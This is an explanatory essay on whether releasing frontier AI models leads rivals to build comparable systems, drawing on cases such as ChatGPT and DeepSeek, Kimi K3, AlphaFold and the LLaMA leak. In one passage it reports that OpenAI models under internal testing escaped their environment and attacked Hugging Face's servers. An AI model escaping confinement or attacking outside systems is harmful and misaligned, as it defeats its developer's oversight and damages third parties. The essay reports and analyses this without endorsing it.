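# Does releasing a powerful AI model make similar systems more likely to be built?

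## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and when one releases something new, others usually have something similar before long. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, observed that other developers commonly matched or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years. The first release probably caused some of these later systems. But the rivals may already have been working on the same thing, with the same kind of chips and the same published research, in which case they would have finished anyway.

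The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model. A developer that keeps a model to itself gives up revenue, and the public loses the use of the model. If rivals would build similar systems just as soon anyway, withholding the model does nothing to limit the number of such systems. If the release prompts rivals to build them, the developer bears some responsibility for those systems as well as its own.

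### How a frontier model comes to exist

People in the field call the most capable models at a given time the frontier. A frontier model is a neural network, which is a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights then hold what the model has learned.

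The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, divides the work of building a model into stages. Developers collect and clean the data, then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, which needs less computing power but more labour, staff refine the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as content filters and web search. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

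To build a similar system, a developer needs computing power ("compute"), data, working methods and skilled people. No release provides all four. Releasing a model's weights comes closest, because they are in effect the stored result of compute, data and labour that someone else paid for. Anyone who has the weights can run the model for far less than it cost to make, and can train it further.

As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, leads the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses to compare publicly available models. The best model whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about three months behind.

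### From a published result to open weights

"Release" covers any step that gives people outside the developer access to a system or knowledge of it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, only a small group knows that the system exists. A slightly more open option is to announce a result without giving outsiders access to the model, as Google did with its image generator Imagen. Rivals then learn that such a system is possible and, if a technical paper accompanies the announcement, perhaps how to build one.

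With hosted access, users send requests to the developer's servers and get back the model's outputs, through a chat application or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send the requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own data. In both cases, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor use, add filters and cut off a customer, but someone else can still use the outputs to train another model, a practice called distillation.

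An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared it to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with." Releasing the weights is irreversible. Zhang (2026) pointed out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can then no longer update the safeguards or shut the system down, as it could if it hosted the model.

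Newspapers often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model. Few developers release all of this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the recipe for its data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model typically lacks what they would need to recreate it from scratch.

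Solaiman's paper makes a related distinction between access to a model and the components for replicating it, such as the training code and the settings of the training run. One company might sell millions of people access to a model without publishing anything about how it was made, while another publishes its method but keeps the model private. The second company may well have released more of what others would need to build something similar.

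Developers can also release a model in stages or withhold it. In 2019 OpenAI released four sizes of its language model GPT-2, smallest first, over nine months. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies worry about unreleased models.

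Models, and information about them, sometimes become public without the developer choosing to release them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them; within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer, Stability AI, opened hosted access, before the planned release. A leak can also reveal that a model exists without making the model itself available. Anthropic left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to the public through a misconfigured website system, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), and this is how the public learned of Mythos.

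Theft is a hostile form of leak. It can happen before a model is released, so withholding the model does not rule it out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of a frontier model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

Escape is a separate case, in which the system itself acts outside the environment its developer confined it to. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, describe how OpenAI models under internal testing attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. An escape of this kind exposes outsiders to what a model can do, but it doesn't necessarily give anyone a copy of the weights.

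### Whether, when and by whom

A comparable system, in what follows, is one that somebody else builds and that matches the first on a stated measure of capability. The ten thousandth download of an open-weight model is a copy and does not count. (It may do as much harm as a new system, but that is a separate matter.)

A release might change whether anyone builds a comparable system, when they build it, or who builds it. The most common mistake is to treat an effect on when a system is built as an effect on whether it is built. Suppose a company releases a model in January and a rival builds an equivalent in June, but would have built it in December without the release. The release brought the rival's system forward by six months. Someone counting systems in September would find two where there would otherwise have been one, and might conclude that the rival's system exists only because of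 the release, even though there would have been two by the following January either way.

The question "Would a rival have built a similar system anyway?" has no definite answer unless it specifies a date. Timing matters because even six months may be a large part of the time available for testing safeguards, and the rival's early system may speed up a third company's work. A delay can also mean that the rival never builds the system, if in the meantime a law prohibits it or investors stop funding it.

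A release can change who builds similar systems without changing when the second one appears. In November 2020 DeepMind, a Google company, announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins. By late 2022 a group of researchers had reproduced it as OpenFold, which they gave away. Anyone with a suitable computer could now use a capability that had belonged to one of the richest laboratories in the world. If only equally rich companies had built comparable systems, there might have been just as many of them, but the consequences might have been quite different.

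### Enabling, motivating and deterring

A release can affect other developers in three ways. It can enable them by lowering the cost of building a similar system or making success more likely. It can motivate them by raising the reward they expect or their fear of falling behind, or it can deter them.

A simple rule helps to keep these apart. A developer builds a system if the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost. The chance here is the developer's own estimate, which may be badly wrong. Laboratories don't actually decide by doing this calculation, but the rule shows where a release can affect the decision.

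In a made-up example, a project costs 100 and is worth 400 if it succeeds, so it is worth starting only if the chance of success is above 25%. A developer that puts the chance at 30% expects to get back 120 and goes ahead, while one that puts it at 20% expects 80 and stays out. The table starts with the developer that stays out and changes its circumstances.

| Circumstances | Chance | Value | Cost | Chance × value | Build? |
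|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has released anything | 20% | 400 | 100 | 80 | No |
| A rival shows that the thing works | 30% | 400 | 100 | 120 | Yes |
| A rival's published methods save money | 20% | 400 | 70 | 80 | Yes |
| Failure to keep up would lose the developer 150 of existing business | 20% | 550 | 100 | 110 | Yes |
| A rival shows that the thing works, then gives it away | 30% | 250 | 100 | 75 | No |
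| A rival shows that the thing works, then an accident brings costly new rules | 30% | 400 | 130 | 120 | No |

A bare announcement mainly raises other developers' estimates of their chance of success. Published methods do that too, and they also lower the cost of building a similar system, since later developers can skip experiments that failed. Hosted access reveals less about how to build the system, but it shows rivals how many people will pay for it, which is evidence of its value. For developers willing to start from someone else's model, open weights lower the cost more than the other forms of release do.

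A release can also discourage developers from building similar systems. A free rival product takes customers, which reduces the reward for building another one, and a company that can use the free model may have no reason to train its own. The same release can therefore enable a small laboratory and deter a large one. Motivation also doesn't depend on optimism. The developer in the fourth row is no more hopeful than it was in the first, but it builds because it has more to lose by not building.

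A release changes the decisions only of developers who are close to breaking even. A developer that sees a 60% chance of success expects a return of 240 and will build regardless of what its rivals publish. One that sees a 5% chance expects 20 and would stay out even if the news doubled its estimate. The effect of a release on whether others build therefore depends on how many developers were close to breaking even. The confident developer may still finish sooner because of what it learns from the release, which changes when its system is built.

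The rule leaves out hard limits, since a developer may find the project well worth its cost and still be unable to buy what it needs. Liang Wenfeng, chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, told investors that a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips and that Huawei could supply 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. A paper or demonstration cannot make up such a shortfall, but downloaded weights might ease it by saving the builder part of the training.

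### Why the order of events proves little

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Neither company had time to copy the other. They had similar chips, had read the same papers and were both pursuing the idea of letting a model reason at length before it answers. If one result had come out eight months after the other, the later one would have looked very much like imitation.

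Release dates can mislead, even about who was first. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced the stronger Gopher 19 months later, in December 2021. But Anderljung and colleagues noticed that Gopher's documentation suggests DeepMind had developed it by December 2020. That would make the real gap about seven months, short enough that some of the work on Gopher may have begun before GPT-3 appeared. Raschka gives the same caution about 2026 scores, since laboratories may have reached them earlier with private models.

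Other causes also affect when similar systems are released. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI reportedly delayed its releases in autumn 2026 because it had lost access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In that case, a longer gap between an American model and Zhipu's comparable model would reflect American trade policy, regardless of what the American developer had published.

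Finding what a release caused requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, which is called the counterfactual. Risk assessors face the same difficulty when they estimate the "marginal risk" of an open-weight model, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of models and other technologies already available. Zhang notes that such estimates need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

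We have to rely on indirect evidence instead, and the most useful kind depends on the question. To learn whether a release changes when similar systems are built, we can look at cases where a developer kept a capability secret, and compare how long rivals took to match it with how long they took after an open release. To learn whether a release leads to systems that would not otherwise be built, the best evidence is dated records of decisions. A budget or chip order that appeared after a release, at a company with no earlier plans, is stronger evidence than any sequence of launch dates. To learn whether a release changes who builds them, we can look at what newcomers started from and ask what they would have used otherwise. Even with such evidence, it can be hard to tell how much each factor contributed. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier in July 2026, officials in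 Washington blamed distillation, and Transformer observed that nobody outside the company knew how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' skill.

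## Have past releases led others to start building?

A release may persuade another company to start building even if it gives that company no technical help. But much of what people describe as a reaction to a release doesn't add a developer to the field, such as when a company puts out a product it had already built or spends more on a project already under way. Decisions to start a project are hard to document, because companies announce products and budgets far more often than they explain why they began.

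### ChatGPT and the origins of DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with only a short description of its methods, so its early influence came mostly from its popularity. The most specific claim that it led someone to start building language models is about DeepSeek. A source "familiar with the situation" told the newsletter AI Under Heaven that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was looking for an ambitious project and was also considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. ChatGPT convinced him that language models were worth pursuing.

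That is one unnamed person's recollection years after the event, but earlier evidence supports part of it. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, an investment fund that Liang had founded and that trades using mathematical models. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports that the fund set up an AI company in 2019 and built a cluster of 1,100 chips. Two years later it invested 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) in a second cluster with some 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Only a few other Chinese companies owned that many. One of Liang's business partners remembered him talking when they first met about a cluster of that size "to train his own models" (*Financial Times*, quoted in Fortune, 2025). Liang therefore had the chips, the most expensive part of building a large language model, about a year before ChatGPT appeared.

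Liang doesn't seem to have had a language-model project. In the 2023 interview he attributed the chips to curiosity about what AI could do, and said that trading alone would have needed only a few. Hiring for the new team began at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT "became popular", and High-Flyer named the company DeepSeek in May 2023. This timeline fits the unnamed source's story. It is more convincing because it comes from Liang, who was recruiting at the time and had good reason to present the project as a long-held conviction instead.

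Liang also mentioned an earlier release, OpenAI's GPT-3, which he said had made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing power. He bought the 10,000 chips the year after. If ChatGPT had never appeared, High-Flyer would still have had the chips and the interest, and another company's chatbot might have had the same effect on Liang a year or two later. The evidence supports the claim that ChatGPT determined when DeepSeek turned to language models, but it is much weaker support for the claim that DeepSeek would never have done so without it.

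The chips also help to explain why a product launch could make such a difference. A company that has already paid for its computing power needs to spend little more, so a modest rise in its estimate of success can persuade it to go ahead. Few other companies were in that position, and the excitement over ChatGPT discouraged some developers. By May 2023, Yu told Liang, many Chinese start-ups had given up on building their own general-purpose models because the big technology companies had entered the field.

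### Google already had a chatbot

Google's reaction to ChatGPT was different and is much better documented. In December 2022, Grant and Metz described a "code red" at the company in *The New York Times*. Citing a memo and an audio recording, they reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups and that Google was reassigning staff from research and other departments to build AI products. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Decoder, managers wanted to add generative AI within months to every Google service with more than a billion users.

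Google was already working on chatbots before ChatGPT's release. Its researchers had invented the technology underlying ChatGPT, and the company had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had kept from the public. Grant and Metz pointed to two reasons for its caution. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue, and one that produced false or offensive answers could damage the brand. After ChatGPT's release, Google had more to lose by waiting, because a rival had accepted the risk and was taking customers.

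In October 2025, Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He had an interest in denying that OpenAI had caught Google unprepared, but LaMDA's existence makes his claim plausible. He also said that after ChatGPT's release, Google began the Gemini series of models and merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. These were large changes, but Google had already trained a language model three times the size of GPT-3. ChatGPT led Google to release sooner and concentrate its spending, but it did not bring a new developer into the field.

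### DeepSeek R1 and the "Sputnik moment"

DeepSeek caused alarm in January 2025 when it released its R1 model with open weights. R1 came close to the best American systems, and the company reported a training cost of about $6 million, though this figure covered only the final training run of the underlying model. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recounts that the investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment, referring to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 prompted the United States to found NASA and spend heavily on science.

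R1's effect on the founding of new American projects is harder to determine. The largest American AI announcement that month was Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. It came one day after R1's release, so its backers must have been negotiating it well before then. R1's main selling point was that it reasoned at length before answering, and OpenAI had already released a model that did this in September 2024.

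R1 had a clearer effect on what American companies gave away. OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. Eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history about releasing weights, though he added that some colleagues disagreed and that it was not the top priority. In March 2025 he announced an open-weight model, saying that OpenAI had been thinking about one for a long time. The company released two, called gpt-oss, in August. Altman told CNBC that month that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was a major reason for the decision, though not the only one.

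The person in charge named the cause within months of the decision, which is unusually direct testimony. It still calls for some caution, because competition with China was a welcome explanation in Washington, where the Trump administration had called for more open-weight models in July. OpenAI also already sold stronger models than the gpt-oss models, although it had to train those for the release. R1 probably caused OpenAI to release weights that it would otherwise have kept or never produced, but OpenAI was building frontier models regardless.

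Other companies did not all respond the same way. In June 2025 two experts argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should make its models more open, according to Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025). But Meta, the American company best known for open models, released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) judged it even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models because outsiders had so little access to it.

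Reflection AI is the best candidate for a company that started building frontier models because of R1. The American company was founded in 2024 to build software that writes code. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion to develop frontier open-weight models, and its chief executive, Misha Laskin, described DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen series as a wake-up call. Laskin said this while raising money, when the Chinese threat made a good pitch, but the company did change its plans. It announced its first model, Beam, a year after the funding round.

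### Kimi K3 and the American open-weight releases

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Eight days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. Microsoft later counted more than 270 signatories. Many reports treated the letter as a response to K3. The timing suggests a link, but NDTV Profit's *Kimi Effect?* pointed out that the letter mentions neither Moonshot nor China.

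In *Open letters about AI development*, the software developer Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent American restrictions on open weights. That reading fits the circumstances better. The Hindustan Times reported in July that some officials wanted to blacklist Chinese developers or warn companies against using their models, and the signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions". K3 may well have prompted the letter by making such restrictions seem more likely. But signing it did not commit anyone to building anything, and several of the leading signatories sell the chips and cloud services that other people's open models run on.

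New American models did follow. Meta released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August and a much larger one, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. Meta claimed the larger model rivalled the leading Chinese systems, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said in April, three months before K3, that the Muse family would include open models, as Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported at the time.

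Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, concludes that Muse Spark Open was most likely Muse Spark 1.2, a model Meta already had, with extra safety training. So K3 could at most have affected when Meta released the weights, or removed any doubt about whether to release them. Even the timing may have had more to do with Reflection and the French company Mistral, which announced models that same week but had not yet released the weights. Meta released a stronger model before either of them did. Reflection's Beam can't be a response to K3 either, since Reflection had chosen its course nine months before K3 appeared.

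Demand for open-weight models was also growing for other reasons. In June the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model for about three weeks, which led many companies to examine how much they depended on a single supplier and try open-weight alternatives. Zuckerberg also had political reasons for emphasizing China. When he released Muse Glimmer, he asked for looser rules on training data so that American open models could compete with foreign ones, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

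K3 could yet matter more to little-known developers. About a week before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little computing power to reach the frontier. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* describes how Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, then came close with K3. Founders and investors elsewhere may conclude that a small team has a better chance than they thought. K3 came out less than five months ago, so a laboratory started for this reason would not have much to show yet.

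### The Soviet bomb

Historians have much better records for an older example, the Soviet atomic project. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that the project was almost three years old when Hiroshima was bombed in August 1945, although the bombing is often said to have set it off. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. Soviet spies were also reporting on British research. The government approved a small programme that September, and early in 1943 it put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge.

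The Soviet bomb programme stayed small until Hiroshima. Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than a hundred staff in the spring of 1944. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin created a committee under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, with power to take whatever people and materials the project needed. Hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners, worked on it, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

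Proof that a technology works may matter more to the people who decide how much to spend on it than to the experts. Kurchatov and his colleagues hardly needed Hiroshima to convince them that a bomb was possible, because they had been reading detailed intelligence from the American project. But Stalin, who controlled the budget, had not treated the bomb as urgent until Hiroshima showed him that it worked and what it would mean to face a rival who had one. Similarly, though on a far smaller scale, Google's engineers already had a working chatbot, but the people above them changed their priorities only after a competitor succeeded.

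The end of the war in Europe also helped the Soviet project that summer by freeing factories and workers. Soviet teams in Germany found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds, which eased the shortage that had held Kurchatov back. The spies had also supplied a description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, which they tested successfully in 1951, but for the first test their leaders insisted on copying the American one because it was known to work. So we can't infer from the four years between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test how quickly a country could have built a bomb knowing only that one was possible.

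### EleutherAI's restraint

There is little doubt that GPT-3's publication led to the creation of EleutherAI. The group began in July 2020, within weeks of the publication, when volunteers on the chat service Discord set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. It went on to release a series of open-weight models. The largest, released in February 2022, had 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

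Members of EleutherAI say that they stopped short of building a full equivalent of GPT-3 partly because they did not want to speed up the race to build more powerful systems. They also had a practical reason to stop, because the group depended on donated computing power and a model of GPT-3's size would have needed much more of it. The members may have come to remember this practical limit as a matter of principle. However, they had thought about the risks at the time. In 2021 the group published a defence of releasing large models, arguing that safety researchers needed access to them.

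If the members' account is true, their restraint gained very little time. Meta offered researchers the weights of a model as large as GPT-3 in May 2022, and in July BigScience, an international group of researchers, released another that anyone could download. The example still shows that developers don't always respond to a success by matching it, and that some consider how their own release will affect everyone else. It also shows that one group's choice may matter little when others with more money are working on the same thing.

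### Measured gaps and perceived threats

Fear of falling behind can outlast the release that provoked it. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the research organisation GovAI, argued in December 2026 that American reluctance to slow down depends more on how threatening China seems than on how far behind it is. Qian starts from an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei wrote that the United States can slow down only by as much as its lead over China, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if it slowed any more. This implies that some lead would be large enough, but when Qian asked people in Washington how large, nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better.

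Perceptions of the gap between US and Chinese AI have changed more than the measured gap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and comparisons of general capability over the past year have consistently shown a gap. Yet many people still believe that China is catching up or even winning. Qian describes them as "living in the DeepSeek shock". They accept that China trails on the benchmarks but suspect that it has some advantage the benchmarks miss.

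Qian examines six such supposed advantages. Three are inputs to AI development (talent, electricity and data), and three concern its use (commercial products, the popularity of open-weight models, and the spread of AI through the economy). China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but this cannot make up for the advanced chips it lacks. Well-known researchers have returned to China from America, but 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at such institutions in 2025. Qian thinks people mistake China's ambitions for achievements, its resources for usable capabilities, and a few striking examples for what is typical. As long as they do, "get ahead first" will remain an argument against slowing down, whatever the size of the lead.

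Public statements partly support this. In clips that Brookings played on a podcast in June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States "cannot lose" the AI arms race to China. But officials do sometimes base their arguments on the measured gap. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that every month counted. Someone who expects a few months' lead to decide a military contest could accept all of Qian's figures and still refuse to slow down.

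Self-interest is another explanation. American technology companies have warned of a race with China since about 2018, long before R1, and have used the warning to argue for lighter regulation and more military contracts, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Chinese releases may have strengthened a case these companies were already making. If so, correcting the public's picture of Chinese AI would change less than Qian hopes, because the companies would still profit from the idea of a race.

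Some reasons to want a larger lead also do not depend on misjudging China. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that the Chinese government is more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead. Qian's question applies here too, because unless someone says in advance what lead would count as comfortable, the United States will never have to stop widening it and start negotiating.

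## What do published methods and weights give other builders?

A company that sets out to match a rival's model can usually draw on a paper, code, a dataset or model weights published by the rival or someone else in the field. Open weights let the company use a model at once and adapt it to its own purposes. They help much less with building a better model, because they are the result of training and don't include what is needed to repeat it.

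### What each published item saves

Builders who know that a method works know where to spend their money. A published description of the architecture, meaning how the parts of the network fit together, also saves them design work. Reflection AI, the start-up that turned to frontier models after DeepSeek's releases, largely followed DeepSeek's published design for the "mixture of experts" in its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Most of Beam's layers contain 256 separate blocks, and a router picks eight of them for each piece of text, so only 23 billion of the model's 501 billion weights are used at a time. Reflection still had to alter the design because the routing can become unstable late in a large training run.

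Published training settings save experiments. The most important is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. If it is too high, training breaks down, and if it is too low, the run wastes computing power. The best value changes with the size of the model, so a builder can't simply copy someone else's. Reflection estimated it with a formula:

learning rate = C × N^(−α) × D^(−0.32) × B^0.5

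Here N is the number of active weights, D the amount of training text and B the amount of text the model processes in each step. Reflection took the exponents 0.32 and 0.5 from other people's research, so it only had to find C and α, which it did by training many small models.

Published code saves engineering time, especially code that keeps thousands of chips working together. A published dataset can save a great deal of work collecting and cleaning data. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. It wrote its own text-extraction software because the open-source tools often damaged or dropped mathematics and code. It also found that the standard published filters would have thrown away 80–88% of the technical web text it wanted to keep. A builder that relied only on published methods would have lost much of this text without knowing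 it.

Anyone content with a published model as it is can use its weights instead of developing their own, but they still need hardware to run it. On the index that Mozilla used in September 2026, the best open model that fits on one server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

### How GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier tried to estimate these savings in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022). He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. DeepMind apparently had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's publication. It took 23 months for a developer to share the weights of a model about as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B. OPT was about 2% less accurate on average over 14 tests, and Meta gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved.

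Before Meta released OPT, GPT-3-like models spread mostly through what Cottier calls incremental research, where a developer makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better model. He counted nine such models, none with widely available weights. OPT was a deliberate replication of GPT-3. Once Meta shared it, more organisations had obtained a GPT-3-like model through open publication than had trained one. Hundreds or thousands of researchers could now get a model that Cottier thinks no university group or very small company had built alone.

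The main barrier to building a model like GPT-3 was computing power. Cottier estimated that OpenAI spent $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million on all the project's computing, including experiments and failed attempts. For OPT, Meta spent about $1.7 million on the final run and $6 million on all computing, partly because it had newer chips. For a typical project of this kind, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as gathering the raw text.

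Skill was the next barrier, and money could partly replace it. With about $10 million for computing, a developer could make some mistakes and would need only about four people with two years' relevant experience between them. With $2 million, the developer would have to get almost everything right, and perhaps three to seven laboratories could have done that. Running a finished model was far cheaper. A day's use of BLOOM, BigScience's free model of similar size, cost about $240 and produced 150 million words.

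The table gives Cottier's estimates of what publishing each item saved other builders, or would have saved them.

| Item | Estimated saving | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| The GPT-3 result and the research on scale behind it | 6 months until another developer found the same thing | 1–18 months |
| All training settings | 8% of the computing cost of a replication | 1–20% |
| Training code | 2 months for EleutherAI | 1–6 months |
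| Training code | 2 weeks for Meta | 1–6 weeks |
| A large dataset and the code to prepare it | 4 weeks for EleutherAI | 1–10 weeks |

Code would have saved EleutherAI's volunteers much more time than it would have saved Meta, which had more engineers. Google and DeepMind needed neither code nor data. According to Cottier, they were held back by not knowing how useful such models were and how reliably they improved with size. He therefore ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that sped others up most, ahead of donated computing power and free software tools. His ranking is hard to verify. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, recalled that colleagues had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, though he added that the release gave the work an "organizational push". Cottier warned that many of his figures could be far off and that he was generalising from a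 few cases in one field.

Some of this has changed since 2022. OPT and BLOOM came out too late to be of use to the leading developers, but in September 2026 Mozilla estimated that the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. As Cottier expected, the top laboratories also publish less. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now reveal little about how they make their best models, so detailed recipes come mostly from developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. $10 million is no longer enough to train a model near the frontier from scratch, but it can pay for a lot of further training on an open-weight one.

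### AlphaFold with and without the code

Cottier could only guess how much each withheld item mattered. DeepMind's protein models are a better test, because DeepMind published different things at different times and scientists could measure the imitations against the original.

DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2 in November 2020 at a contest in which teams predict protein structures that nobody has yet published. Other scientists saw the results and heard an outline of the method, but DeepMind released no paper or code for eight months. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second, tried to work out the rest. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* describes how the team took five properties of DeepMind's system and tried many ways of combining them. One network passed information back and forth between the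 protein's sequence and a map of the distances between its parts, and it already did considerably better than the laboratory's contest entry. The team then added a third track for positions in space and called the result RoseTTAFold.

RoseTTAFold came out in July 2021, on the same day as DeepMind's paper and code for AlphaFold 2, and was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 2. So DeepMind's result and an outline of its method were enough for the world's second-best team to come close within eight months. Weaker teams would presumably have taken longer.

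In May 2024, DeepMind published a detailed paper on AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. It withheld the code and weights, offering only limited hosted access. After scientists protested, it released the code that November and made the weights available to academics on request. The start-up Chai Discovery had already released its own version, Chai-1, in September. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released another, Boltz-1, about a week after DeepMind released its code, too soon for the code to have helped much.

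Boltz-1 and Chai-1 both came close to AlphaFold 3. In the Boltz-1 developers' own tests, described in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead on most measures, but the differences on proteins were small enough to be chance. Its lead was clearer on complexes with RNA and DNA, which the developers attributed to extra training data that DeepMind had generated. AlphaFold 3's structures were also more physically plausible, with 58% of its best predictions passing every check, compared with 43% for Boltz-1 and 27% for Chai-1, although a later version of Boltz-1, called Boltz-1x, reached 97%.

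Outside evaluations disagree about whether imitations of AlphaFold 3 have caught up with it. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* tested how well the models predict the binding of antibodies and immune-cell receptors, and AlphaFold 3 generally beat both imitations. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* ranks the newer Boltz-2 slightly below AlphaFold 3, while *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes it as notably better than AlphaFold 3, especially on antibodies. The last is a review that relies on other people's tests, so the measured results deserve more weight. They suggest that withholding the code gave DeepMind a head start of four to six months and a small lead on some tasks.

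Publishing the methods but withholding the model would probably slow competitors more for a frontier language model than it did for AlphaFold. Most of AlphaFold's training data comes from a public archive of protein structures, and training it takes far less computing power than training a frontier language model. Once the paper was out, Chai Discovery and the MIT group had most of what they needed to build similar systems.

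### The LLaMA leak

Outsiders got the weights of Meta's LLaMA without the training code or data. The weights began to leak on 3 March 2023, when someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Within days, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, which they made by fine-tuning the smallest version for under $600. At the end of the month a group from Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna, a chatbot that cost them about $300 to train.

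These projects show how cheap it is to adapt a model after someone else has paid to train it. They are weaker evidence of the leak's effect, because university researchers could get the weights from Meta. Stanford's team had permission, so Alpaca would have existed anyway. The leak mattered more to hobbyists and small companies, who had no other way to get the weights. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 for almost anyone to use, including most businesses, so the leak brought open access to a Meta model forward by only about four months, unless the enthusiasm it caused also helped persuade Meta to release Llama 2.

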